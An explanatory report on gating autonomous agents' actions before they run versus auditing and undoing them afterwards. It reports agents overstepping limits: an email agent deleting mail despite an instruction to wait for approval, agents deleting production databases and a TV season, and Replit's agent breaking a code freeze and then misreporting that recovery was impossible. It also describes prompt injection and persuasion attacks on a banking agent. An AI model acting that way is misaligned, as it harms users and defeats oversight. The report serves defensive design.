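# Authorising actions in advance and undoing them afterwards in autonomous systems that move money or machines

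## Why checking afterwards fails when an action cannot be undone

Autonomous systems are programs and machines that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. Some are AI agents, which are language models connected to other software. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes how these agents act through tool calls, in which the model generates a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters. Tool calls transfer funds, query databases, execute code and send messages. Other autonomous systems place orders on an exchange, pay from an account, or drive the motors of a robot. A faulty decision by any of these systems changes something outside the program, and the people in charge have to choose whether to check decisions before or after they take effect.

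Checking afterwards, or audit, means examining recorded actions once they have taken effect. Checking beforehand, or pre-action authorisation, means deciding whether to allow, refuse or refer a specific action before it takes effect. Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and writes a policy on how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay. Every payment must first pass a gate, a component that applies the policy. The gate might allow small payments to known suppliers and refer large ones to an approver, who may be a person or another model. A fail-closed gate refuses the payment if it cannot complete its check, for example because the list of suppliers is unavailable. The company can also use staged execution, which splits the payment into drawing it up, checking it and releasing it. The release is the commit point, after which the company can no longer abandon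 the payment without outside effect.

Suppose a company pays the wrong supplier. The bank may be able to cancel the payment for a limited time, called the reversal window. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, as when the company restores its accounts database from last night's copy. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. Writers on AI agents often use "rollback" for both. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, apply it to any tool that voids or undoes an agent's actions, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it to include both a return to a saved checkpoint and compensation for effects already committed. The distinction is useful because restoring the database does not bring back the money. Here, an action is irreversible when nobody can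 restore or make good its effects at acceptable cost within the time available, so whether it is irreversible can depend on the deadline.

### The case for audit

Recording an action takes few resources and does not delay it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, cites OpenAI's advice to give users a ledger of what their agent has done, so that they can check its work without the delay of approving each step. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime.

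A log can also reveal patterns that a check on one action would miss, such as two hundred payments that each fall just below a spending limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that logs include the instruction behind an action, the permissions in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the gate's decision. Monitoring software can learn an agent's usual behaviour from these records and flag odd sequences of calls. An investigator can use them to trace an action back to the person who asked for it, which is the first step in deciding who is responsible.

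Checking beforehand stops people from doing legitimate work, a drawback that its advocates tend to understate. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagined an employee who comes in early with a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The rules forbid the employee to edit the file, and the administrator cannot be found. Povey proposed "optimistic" access control, in which the computer grants the unusual request and records it, and an administrator can later reverse the change if it was improper.

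As Povey stated, the scheme assumes that users are generally trustworthy and rarely need such exceptions, and that an administrator can recover from the damage. The system still blocks actions classed as dangerous, and it runs an optimistic action only if someone has certified in advance a compensating action to undo it.

In *Retroactive Security* (2013), the computer scientist Butler Lampson took the argument further, calling access control a failure and proposing to put most of the effort into dealing with breaches after they happen. He argued that burglars stay out of houses because they fear jail, and that the financial system is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. He would keep access control, but in a much coarser form, with authentication and auditing as the most important features. Povey had reached the opposite conclusion about money, judging that the risk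 of fraud in accounting and financial systems outweighed the benefits of optimism. The two may have had different transactions in mind. Lampson's claim allows that banks cannot undo some transactions, and an autonomous system with a payment account could make those.

### Four conditions for relying on audit

Lampson's two examples work for different reasons. The police can find and punish a burglar, and a bank can reverse a payment. Put together with Povey's assumptions, they suggest that audit is enough when four things hold:

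- Someone notices the harm before it spreads.
- Someone can restore the earlier state.
- A remedy exists that makes the victim whole.
- Someone can correct whoever, or whatever, was responsible.

Restoration and compensation can partly replace each other. Prompt and complete restoration leaves little to compensate, and a refund can settle the loss of something that cannot be restored. Nothing replaces early notice and correction in this way.

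Seeing an action go wrong helps only if someone can stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting mail anyway. Yue saw this happening but could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. Other failures happen too fast for anyone to intervene. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup, in a single call. This reportedly took nine seconds (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*). In 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

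Slower harms can go unnoticed because the person who suffers them has no access to the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) raises this problem for people who never delegated anything to the agent, such as someone whose booking it cancels. Chan and colleagues point out that a company would also not observe the effects of infectious code that its agent passes to another company's agent.

A log can also accurately record a decision that had no effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a user at a spacecraft control centre selects "Reject", the interface records the choice, and the workflow submits the command anyway. The scenario is illustrative because complete records from defence and aerospace systems are rarely public. The paper's experiments used retail tools and publicly available automation workflows to test whether approvals control what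 happens.

Few published designs include a way to restore what an action changed. Only two of the technical artifacts reviewed for *When Agents Act Unwatched* clearly described recovery or rollback. Many offered retries, which help an agent finish a task but may make an external harm worse. For example, a retry after a mistaken refund can produce a second refund. Some offered snapshots, which restore files but do not recall emails the agent has already sent. A survey of agent memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and that count combines three distinct operations. These figures describe research literature, so they may understate what commercial services with ordinary backups can recover.

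Compensation and correction depend on reaching someone who can pay or be corrected, but *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the people behind an agent may be outside the jurisdiction, dead, hard to locate or too poor for a court judgment to matter. Turning to the agent itself does not obviously help. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual means of governing human agents, have no simple analogues for AI agents. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it generated an admission that it had violated it, but the admission had no consequences for the agent. Unlike courts, engineers can repair a program and install the repair in every copy, which protects future users but does not help people the copies have already harmed.

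Economists have studied a similar problem in accident law. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making people pay after an accident with regulating them beforehand. He identified four factors that affect the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape suit, and administrative cost. Liability is weaker when those who cause harm can't pay or might escape suit, while regulation is limited by the regulator's imperfect knowledge. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally advantageous. The parallel with autonomous agents seems close. A gate that approves actions in advance also has imperfect knowledge, because it must decide before anyone has seen how the action turns out, and past audits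 are one of the few ways to improve its policy.

### Gray's three classes of action

Database engineers faced the question of which actions allow an undo long before AI agents existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, treated a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no lasting effect. A transfer between two accounts should never debit one without crediting the other. To say what happens when a transaction fails halfway, Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, divided actions into three classes:

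- Unprotected actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- Protected actions are ones that the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. Ordinary changes to a database belong here.
- Real actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray also listed committing a transaction as a real action, though it happens entirely in software. Once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can alter its effects. Gray called this second transaction a compensating transaction. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone runs a second payment for the difference. Bookkeepers had long followed the same rule, annotating an error and adding a correcting entry without altering the old one.

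A system undoes protected actions by using a log. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unrolled on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. Theseus could retrace his steps with the string, but he could not use it to revive the Minotaur, which was not a protected object. To make undoing possible, Gray's log records hold the old value of the changed object as well as the new one, and the system keeps them on storage that should survive a failure. An audit trail can record who deleted a table, when and on whose instruction, without containing a copy of the table needed to restore it.

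Gray's account also explains why errors discovered late are so hard to undo. If a second transaction has read the results of a first, undoing the first means undoing the second, which may already have committed. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits, and Gray recommends that they also delay real actions until then. An agent that emails customers a wrong price list has no such protection, because they can place orders immediately. One early proposal was to record every dependency, so that a correction could pass automatically to each later transaction that had used the wrong data. Gray reports that Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that this dependency information grows exponentially.

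Bruce Lindsay of IBM later wrote in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008) that one can compensate for real actions even though one cannot undo them. His example was a fired missile, for which the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit corrects the inventory and the apology is a new action towards the people harmed, but neither repairs the damage. An engineer can write a compensating transaction for any action, so the existence of one is little evidence that the victim will recover what they lost.

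### Five harms compared

The table applies the four conditions to five harms that an autonomous system could cause. An irrevocable transfer here means one that the sender cannot recall under the payment system's rules.

| Harm | Does someone notice before it spreads? | Can someone restore the earlier state? | Can a remedy make the victim whole? | Can someone correct the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
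| Overwritten file with a backup | Usually, unless others have already used the file | Yes, if the backup works | Yes, apart from lost time | Yes |
| Leaked secret | Often not, because copying takes seconds | No | Sometimes, if the secret is replaceable | Yes, but too late for this victim |
| Card payment | Usually, on the statement | Often, through a dispute | Usually, though the merchant may bear the loss | Usually |
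| Irrevocable transfer | Perhaps, but notice does not stop it | Only if the recipient sends the money back | Only if the recipient or someone else pays | The agent, yes; a dishonest recipient, perhaps not |
| Crushed hand | At once, and too late | No | In part | Yes, but too late for this victim |

Whether even an overwritten file can be recovered depends on the systems around it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, recovered its data, apparently in full. The disruption still lasted more than 30 hours, and some of PocketOS's customers could barely operate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a Swedish television production's server deleted the finished season of a competition show in autumn 2026.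 The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, which may well be fair as far as the backups are concerned.

Chan and colleagues mention leaks of sensitive information among the unintended actions that standard undo processes could help with. That seems right for a password, which its owner can replace, but wrong for a medical record, because deleting the original post does not delete a copy that a stranger already has. They also say that physical harm caused by robots cannot be undone, so prevention or compensation may be more appropriate.

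The two payments are both entries in computer systems and could be for the same sum, but a set of rules separates them. Banks can void fraudulent transactions, and US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reversal also has drawbacks. Merchants find it harder to predict demand when cancellation rates vary, and developers who count on easy reversal have less reason to supervise their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums or deductibles, so that the people who could have prevented an error bear part of its cost.

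The common assumption that software mistakes can be fixed and physical ones are permanent is only a rough guide. Most office software has an undo button, and a crushed hand is permanent harm, but a leaked medical record cannot be made private again, and a robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can usually take it down. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, as summarised in the *Singapore Consensus*, lists irreversible actions of either kind among the triggers for human approval, along with high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set themselves.

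Whether a command can be undone can also change. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, had no such delay. Railway then extended the delay to those deletions, so a person can now notice an agent's deletion the next morning and cancel it.

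## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

If a person had to approve every action, the approvals would use up most of the time the agent saves. A practical gate therefore lets most actions through after a quick check and holds a few for closer review. One obvious way to choose those few is by how far each action can be undone.

### Reversibility in planning theory

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as where each package is. In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) call an action a reversible in a state s if, after a is applied, some sequence of actions π can return the system to s, written π[a[s]] = s. Loading a package onto a truck is reversible because unloading it at the same place restores every fact.

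A stronger property, uniform reversibility, requires the same sequence of actions to restore the earlier state, whatever that state was. Overwriting a value usually isn't reversible in this sense. Suppose an agent sets a customer's credit limit to $5,000. The result is the same whether the old limit was $1,000 or $3,000, so no single sequence can restore the old limit in both cases. Restoring it requires knowing the old value, which is why Gray's log records had to hold it.

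An AI agent's tool resembles what planners call an action schema, a template with blanks for details such as the truck, package and place. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extend the definition of reversibility to schemas. A schema is reversible only if every concrete action made from it is, so one irreversible use disqualifies the whole tool. They also show that no algorithm can decide whether a schema is reversible for every possible set of starting conditions. An algorithm can decide this for a fixed list of objects, but may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the description.

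An attempt to undo an action can fail. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of airing a room by opening the door and the window, when the window may break as it closes. Airing the room is then weakly reversible, meaning that there is a chance of restoring the earlier state. If the window cannot break once the door is shut, shutting the door first guarantees restoration, which makes the action strongly reversible. Much commercial compensation is weak in this sense, since a merchant may refuse a refund.

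The planning definition of reversibility sets no limit on time or cost, so an action counts as reversible even if undoing it takes a year and costs more than the original mistake. The definition also covers only the facts in the model. If a planner tracks which messages are in a mailbox but not who has read them, deleting a message counts as restoring the earlier state, even if someone has already read it.

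### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, adapt these ideas to AI agents, and add cost. They separate an agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's state is its context, meaning what it has read and worked out so far, and software can always cut the context back to an earlier point. The world's state may not go back so easily, and they sort actions into four classes by their effect on it:

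- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged. Examples are reading a file and querying a database.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file is the inverse of creating it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a booking for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of data that nobody has backed up.

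The name of the first class, "idempotent", is a little misleading. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent but still changes the world, so "read-only" would be clearer.

Zhai and colleagues then define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (number of available tools)

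The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it depends only on the number of tools of each kind, not on how often the agent uses them or how much money they move. An agent with nine tools for reading and drafting and one for paying suppliers has a ratio of 0.9, yet it can still empty the company's account. Zhai and colleagues use the ratio to derive that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ)·n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses the tools for such actions at least as often as it would if it used all its tools equally, and this agent might make one payment in a hundred steps or fifty payments.

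Their experiment partly supports the ratio. Agents used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports, and the user's request changed partway through. A separate copy of the agents' model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, agents that rolled back the conflicting steps scored 0.19 points below agents that had known the final request from the start. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the gap was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44. The gap was larger when some tools had effects that were hard to undo, but it narrowed as the share of those tools grew.

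### Why one label per tool is too coarse

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label each tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Software that connects to the tool can then skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one.

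None of MCP's four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so an email to a customer counts as additive even though it can't be unsent. Each hint is also the same for every call, but whether a call can be undone depends on its details.

The simplest factors to sort by are the amount and the recipient. A shop can absorb a mistaken refund of $20, but the same tool might also send $20,000. A company can reverse a transfer between its own accounts by making another, but recovering money from a stranger depends on the stranger or the bank. Time also matters. Railway's customers, for example, had 48 hours to cancel a deletion.

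Other people's actions can also prevent an undo. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and sends invitations, but turns out to have used out-of-date calendar data. The software can restore and rerun the first step, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that is not on the new list. The recovery system, also called DART, therefore does not restore a step on its own once a later step has committed to its result.

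Small actions can add up to something permanent. If a company has three copies of a file, an agent can delete one or two and restore them from what remains. Deleting all three loses the file, although the three calls look almost identical. Payments have the same problem, so a gate needs running totals as well as a limit on each payment.

Even a read-only action can contribute to irreversible harm. Searching private email changes nothing, but if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages, an attacker's hidden instructions may make it send the email out. The MCP maintainers conclude that risk depends on the combination of tools in a session, which a label on one tool cannot express. A working group is considering whether software should evaluate some labels when a tool is called.

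In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested rules that depend on a call's arguments. They sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes and applied the rules to recorded agent runs. In 29 of these runs, an attack had led to an identifiable action, and their gate stopped that action for approval every time. A simpler gate that distinguished only reading from writing stopped 18. The finer rules added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The sample of 29 attacks is too small to give a precise catch rate.

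### Who assigns the labels

A tool's developer knows best what it does, but may label it carelessly or dishonestly. MCP's maintainers warn that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so software should not trust that server's hints. Many servers provide no hints. The protocol's default is then to assume that the tool makes destructive changes and deals with outside parties, but software varies in how strictly it follows this default.

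Honest labellers also disagree. Waghmare and Sufi compared the tools' own hints with their draft labels and found differences for 118 of 481 tools, about a quarter. Their own labels are also not a reliable reference. When a reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched the draft.

The company that runs the agent can write the labels itself, which is slow but lets it account for its own backups and contracts. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a human curator described how each tool's effects could be undone. Before each call, POLAR uses these descriptions and the current records to search for steps that would undo it. It scores these steps from 0 to 1 based on the weakest one, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80.

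POLAR was tested on simulated customer service with six models. It raised average task scores in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. In the retail tasks, it often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A return may well be hard to undo, so the system should check that the customer wants it rather than refuse it outright.

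The benefit of the detailed labels is also uncertain. In a follow-up on the airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change gained about as much as the full system, though these scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that POLAR can approve a call it should have stopped if the curator records a way to undo one of a tool's effects but forgets to record another that is irreversible.

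Models can label large numbers of actions at low cost. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and rated 0.8% as irreversible. If that is roughly right, holding only those calls for approval would interrupt an agent about once in 125 calls. But Claude assessed each call in isolation, so it would have missed harm that built up over several calls, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the irreversible share could be quite different for an agent that makes payments.

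### When checking pays

An action's class is not enough to decide whether to check it, because a hard-to-undo action may be trivial and a recoverable one may still cause a large loss. Suppose a company is deciding whether to check a certain type of payment. Let p be the share of payments that are wrong, L the loss from a wrong payment before any recovery, and r the share of that loss the company can later recover. Without a check, the average loss per payment is p·(1 − r)·L.

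A check that catches a share d of the wrong payments avoids p·d·(1 − r)·L. Each check costs c. The check also blocks a share f of the correct payments, at a cost of b each time, which adds (1 − p)·f·b per payment. Checking therefore pays when

p·d·(1 − r)·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b

To see how this works, take some invented numbers. One payment in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), a wrong payment loses $2,000 before recovery, and the check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8). Each check costs $3, and the company wrongly blocks 2% of correct payments at a cost of $10 each. The right-hand side is then 3 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 10, or about $3.20. The left-hand side is $16 × (1 − r), so the answer depends on how much the company can recover:

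| Recoverable share, r | Average loss avoided per payment | Cost of checking per payment | Size of L above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $0.80 | $3.20 | about $8,000 |
| 0.80 | $3.20 | $3.20 | about $2,000 |
| 0.05 | $15.20 | $3.20 | about $420 |

The last column shows why a single spending limit for all payments is inefficient. With these numbers, the company should check irrevocable transfers from about $420 but easily disputed payments only from about $8,000.

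The rule also gives the cost of mislabelling. If the company treats a payment with r = 0.05 as though r were 0.95, it skips a worthwhile check and loses $12.00 on average. The opposite mistake wastes $2.40. When the company cannot tell the two kinds of payment apart, it should run the check when the chance that the payment is hard to recover exceeds about one in six. MCP's pessimistic default makes sense for a group of tools above that threshold. If only 0.8% of the unlabelled calls were irreversible and the stakes were otherwise the same, the default would be wasteful and the company would do better to spend money on labelling.

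The hardest number to estimate may be r. It is an average that depends on the chance that recovery fails, the cost of attempting it, and how quickly someone notices the error. If a bank returns all the money within a day and none afterwards, r is the share of errors that the company discovers within a day. Better auditing raises r and so reduces the number of payments worth checking beforehand.

The error rate is uncertain too, especially for a new agent. An agent that gets one payment in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of making 300 correct payments in a row. The catch rate of 0.8 is a guess; the section on approval by people and by reviewing models gives measured rates.

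### Losses that averages hide

The rule compares averages, which is reasonable when a company makes many payments and can survive any one mistake. It can lead to a bad decision when a single mistake would end the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm has $1 million in capital and that one payment in 100,000 wrongly sends all of it away for good. A check that catches 80% of these errors avoids an average loss of $8 per payment. If the check costs $9 per payment, a firm following the rule would not use it.

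Over 20,000 payments, following that advice would save the firm $20,000 on average, but its chance of bankruptcy would be 18%, compared with 4% if it checked. In the average, savings offset the loss, but a bankrupt firm can't save on further payments because it makes none. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a faulty update makes every copy of an agent repeat the same mistake, several firms could fail on the same day.

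The firm could instead limit its chance of ruin over the whole period. If each payment is wrong with probability p and the check catches a share d of the errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in N payments is 1 − (1 − p·(1 − d))^N. Keeping this below 1% over 20,000 payments would require catching about 95% of errors. A cap may be easier to achieve. If the agent can never send more than $50,000 in total before a person renews its authority, the firm can survive an error that the check misses.

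An operator could put a price on a worker's life and enter it as L, but would keep the savings from fewer checks while the worker bore the loss. No later saving can compensate for a death, and r is zero for the person who dies. A limit on the probability of a fatal movement protects the worker better than a comparison of average costs. Where the robot does not need the movement, the operator can make it physically impossible.

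## Automatic permission checks before an action runs

A spending cap protects a firm only if some component checks every payment the agent proposes against it. The component that takes the fewest resources to run is a gate that applies fixed rules, with no person or model evaluating each case.

### How a fixed-rule gate decides

Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* specifies one such gate, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities, such as charging a payment or reading a file, and its limits, such as the largest amount per transaction. A separate file, the policy pack, contains the rules for one type of action. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software running the agent holds the call until the gate returns a decision.

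The gate needs each request in a standard form. For a refund, the policy pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the gate refuses a request that it cannot evaluate because one is missing. The algorithm then asks these questions in order:

1. Is the passport active? If not, deny.
2. Does the passport list this capability? If not, deny.
3. Is there a policy pack for it? If not, deny.
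4. Has the agent's identity been verified to the level the pack requires? If not, deny.
5. Does the call break any rule in the pack? If so, deny.
6. Does the passport require approval? If so, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

Suppose an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction tries to charge $500. Its passport is active and covers charging payments, the pack exists, and its identity is sufficiently verified, so the request passes the first four steps. At step 5, the gate compares the amount with the $100 limit and denies the charge, so the payment tool never runs. The agent receives a code for an exceeded limit and a short explanation, which it can pass on to the user. The gate also signs and dates a record of the decision, as it does when it allows a call.

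The gate applies the rules before it checks whether a payment needs approval, so it refuses the $500 charge without referring it to anyone. A company that wants a person to consider large payments has to set the hard limit above them. Even then, the approval setting in the published algorithm is a single yes or no, so it would refer small payments as well. The specification includes escalation, but the reference version does not implement it, so companies that need it must build it into their own applications.

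Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes a finer scale, on which an agent might act alone, draft an action for a person to confirm, or wait for authorisation, depending on the risk. One failed check immediately raises the level of oversight for that class of action, and only a sustained run of passes lowers it again. The proposal does not specify how to measure risk, which is probably the hardest part. It is an internet draft, which an individual can post without a standards body's endorsement, and it expires in February 2027.

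A fixed-rule gate adds little delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 ms over 1,000 requests on the company's servers, excluding the time requests took to reach them. Tool calls themselves typically take from 200 ms to several seconds. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports a median of 2.24 ms for a similar gate running on a single workstation. For most office tasks, the gate's refusal of useful work is likely to be a bigger problem than the delay.

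### What the Vault contest measured

Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest called Vault, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. In the first of the contest's five tiers, the policy allowed any recipient and set high limits, and participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In the fifth, which carried a $5,000 prize, the policy was restrictive and none of 879 attempts succeeded.

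The first tier mostly measured the model's own resistance. In 202 attempts the model never requested a transfer, and the gate allowed nearly all the requests it did receive. The fifth tier tested whether persuasion could get past the gate. In several sessions participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the model requested it, but the gate refused. The gate's rules use the amount and recipient and ignore the conversation, so persuading the model doesn't affect them.

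The contest provides much less evidence about whether a gate can distinguish good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke describes the fifth-tier policy as having "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit. Under that policy, step 2 refuses every transfer, including those the account holder wants. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a verifier that refuses everything is safe but useless. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke says that this tier permitted transfers to listed recipients within limits, which is hard to reconcile with the first description.

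A better test would give the agent genuine payments to make under a policy that permits them, then count both the successful attacks and the genuine payments the gate refuses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of ordinary actions and reduce task success by less than 10%. The Vault comparison measured neither, and its participants chose their own tiers, could not see the policy, and mostly tried persuasion rather than attacks on the software. Uchibeke discloses being the founder of APort.

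Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what agents do after a refusal, using simulated airline and retail customer service. Their checker blocked non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. After a block, the larger model completed the task 21% of the time in simpler settings, but recovery was close to zero in complex retail tasks.

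These results may be too pessimistic for checks that use fixed rules. The checker was a language model, the agents were small, and after three refusals in a turn the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that the finding rests on this one study. Whether the finding holds matters for designs such as *Sapien* (2026), which returns each refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself without bothering the user. This saves work only if the agent can find an acceptable alternative.

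### What the guarantee depends on

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem about what they call a Command Gate. The model chooses from a finite list of action types and fills in the parameters. A function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Only trusted code outside the model can turn an allowed action into a real tool call. If σ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that σ denies. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so in practice the guarantee depends on whether a real system meets them.

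The permission check has to be outside the model because a model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. An attacker can hide a fake user instruction in a web page. Training can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that neither training nor a second model reading the same text can rule them out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore treats the model's refusals as a first filter and gives the final decision to an outside control.

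In July 2025, a user of the coding service Replit repeatedly told its agent not to change any code. The agent still ran a destructive database command, which deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* observe that the code freeze existed only as words, while the agent held working credentials for the live database.

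Making sure that every action passes through the gate is harder. Uchibeke's guarantee depends on the software running the agent calling the gate each time. An agent that can write and run code may be able to contact the payment service directly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) leaves this problem open. One remedy is for the payment service to refuse any request without a permit signed by the gate.

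Faramesh uses such permits. Fatmi tried to bypass them by calling the tool directly, by reaching it through different client software and by reusing an old permit for a new action, and reports no successes in 10,000 attempts at each. The paper gives a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own formula means that about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, but the two results are still hard to reconcile.

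The gate must also fail closed. The Open Agent Passport denies a call if the passport is invalid, the policy is missing or the service is unavailable. Operators can switch this off during development, and the log records that they did. However, an outage at the gate stops every payment, which gives operators a reason to let actions through unchecked. Failing closed is also safe only if doing nothing is safe, which is more often true of a payment than of a moving machine.

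### Tying a decision to one exact action

A gate can correctly approve the payment of a supplier's invoice, but if the agent then fills in a different account number, the payment that runs is not the one the gate checked. UT Austin's slides therefore recommend approving one exact effect in one exact state, and never a goal.

Faramesh ties each permit to a specific action with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the action's details. Before calculating it, the gate puts the action's fields in a fixed order and fills in the defaults. Two requests to send the same email therefore produce the same hash even if the agent listed the fields differently, but changing the recipient changes the hash. The permit contains the hash, and the component that performs the action rejects a permit whose hash does not match that action. UT Austin's version adds the approver's identity, an expiry time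 of 15 minutes and a random number that the system accepts only once. Signed purchase mandates apply a similar idea to shopping.

The conversion to canonical form can cause errors. In Fatmi's example, it drops an empty field and a trailing space, which is harmless. If it dropped a field that the payment tool acts on, two payments that differed only in that field would share a permit.

Details of a permission can also disappear after a correct decision. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service can verify the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

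Das (2026), in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, proposes that the component performing an action should independently determine what it is about to execute, including the tool, recipient and parameters, and compare this with what the gate authorised. This would catch any substitution made between the gate and that component. Like Zagarella's document, it is an individual's internet draft, not a standard, and Das has filed related patent applications.

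A permit for one payment should also work only once. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the decision from a single-use grant, which the system checks again when the agent tries to use it. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant for a test transfer, and exactly one attempt succeeded. The test kept its records in one program's memory, so it doesn't show how the method would perform across a company's systems and its bank.

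A single-use permit does not settle what an agent should do if a request times out and it cannot tell whether the payment went through. If the agent repeats the request with the same identifier, the payment service can recognise the duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that the agent may instead make a new plan, split the payment or switch to another tool, and the identifier then no longer matches. They recommend that the system keep a record of the uncertain payment and not assume that the money is still available.

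### Checking again at the moment of execution

Even if the action stays the same, circumstances may change after the check. A colleague may pay an invoice a minute after the gate checked that it was unpaid. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers found it in ten open-source browser agents. It arises there because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

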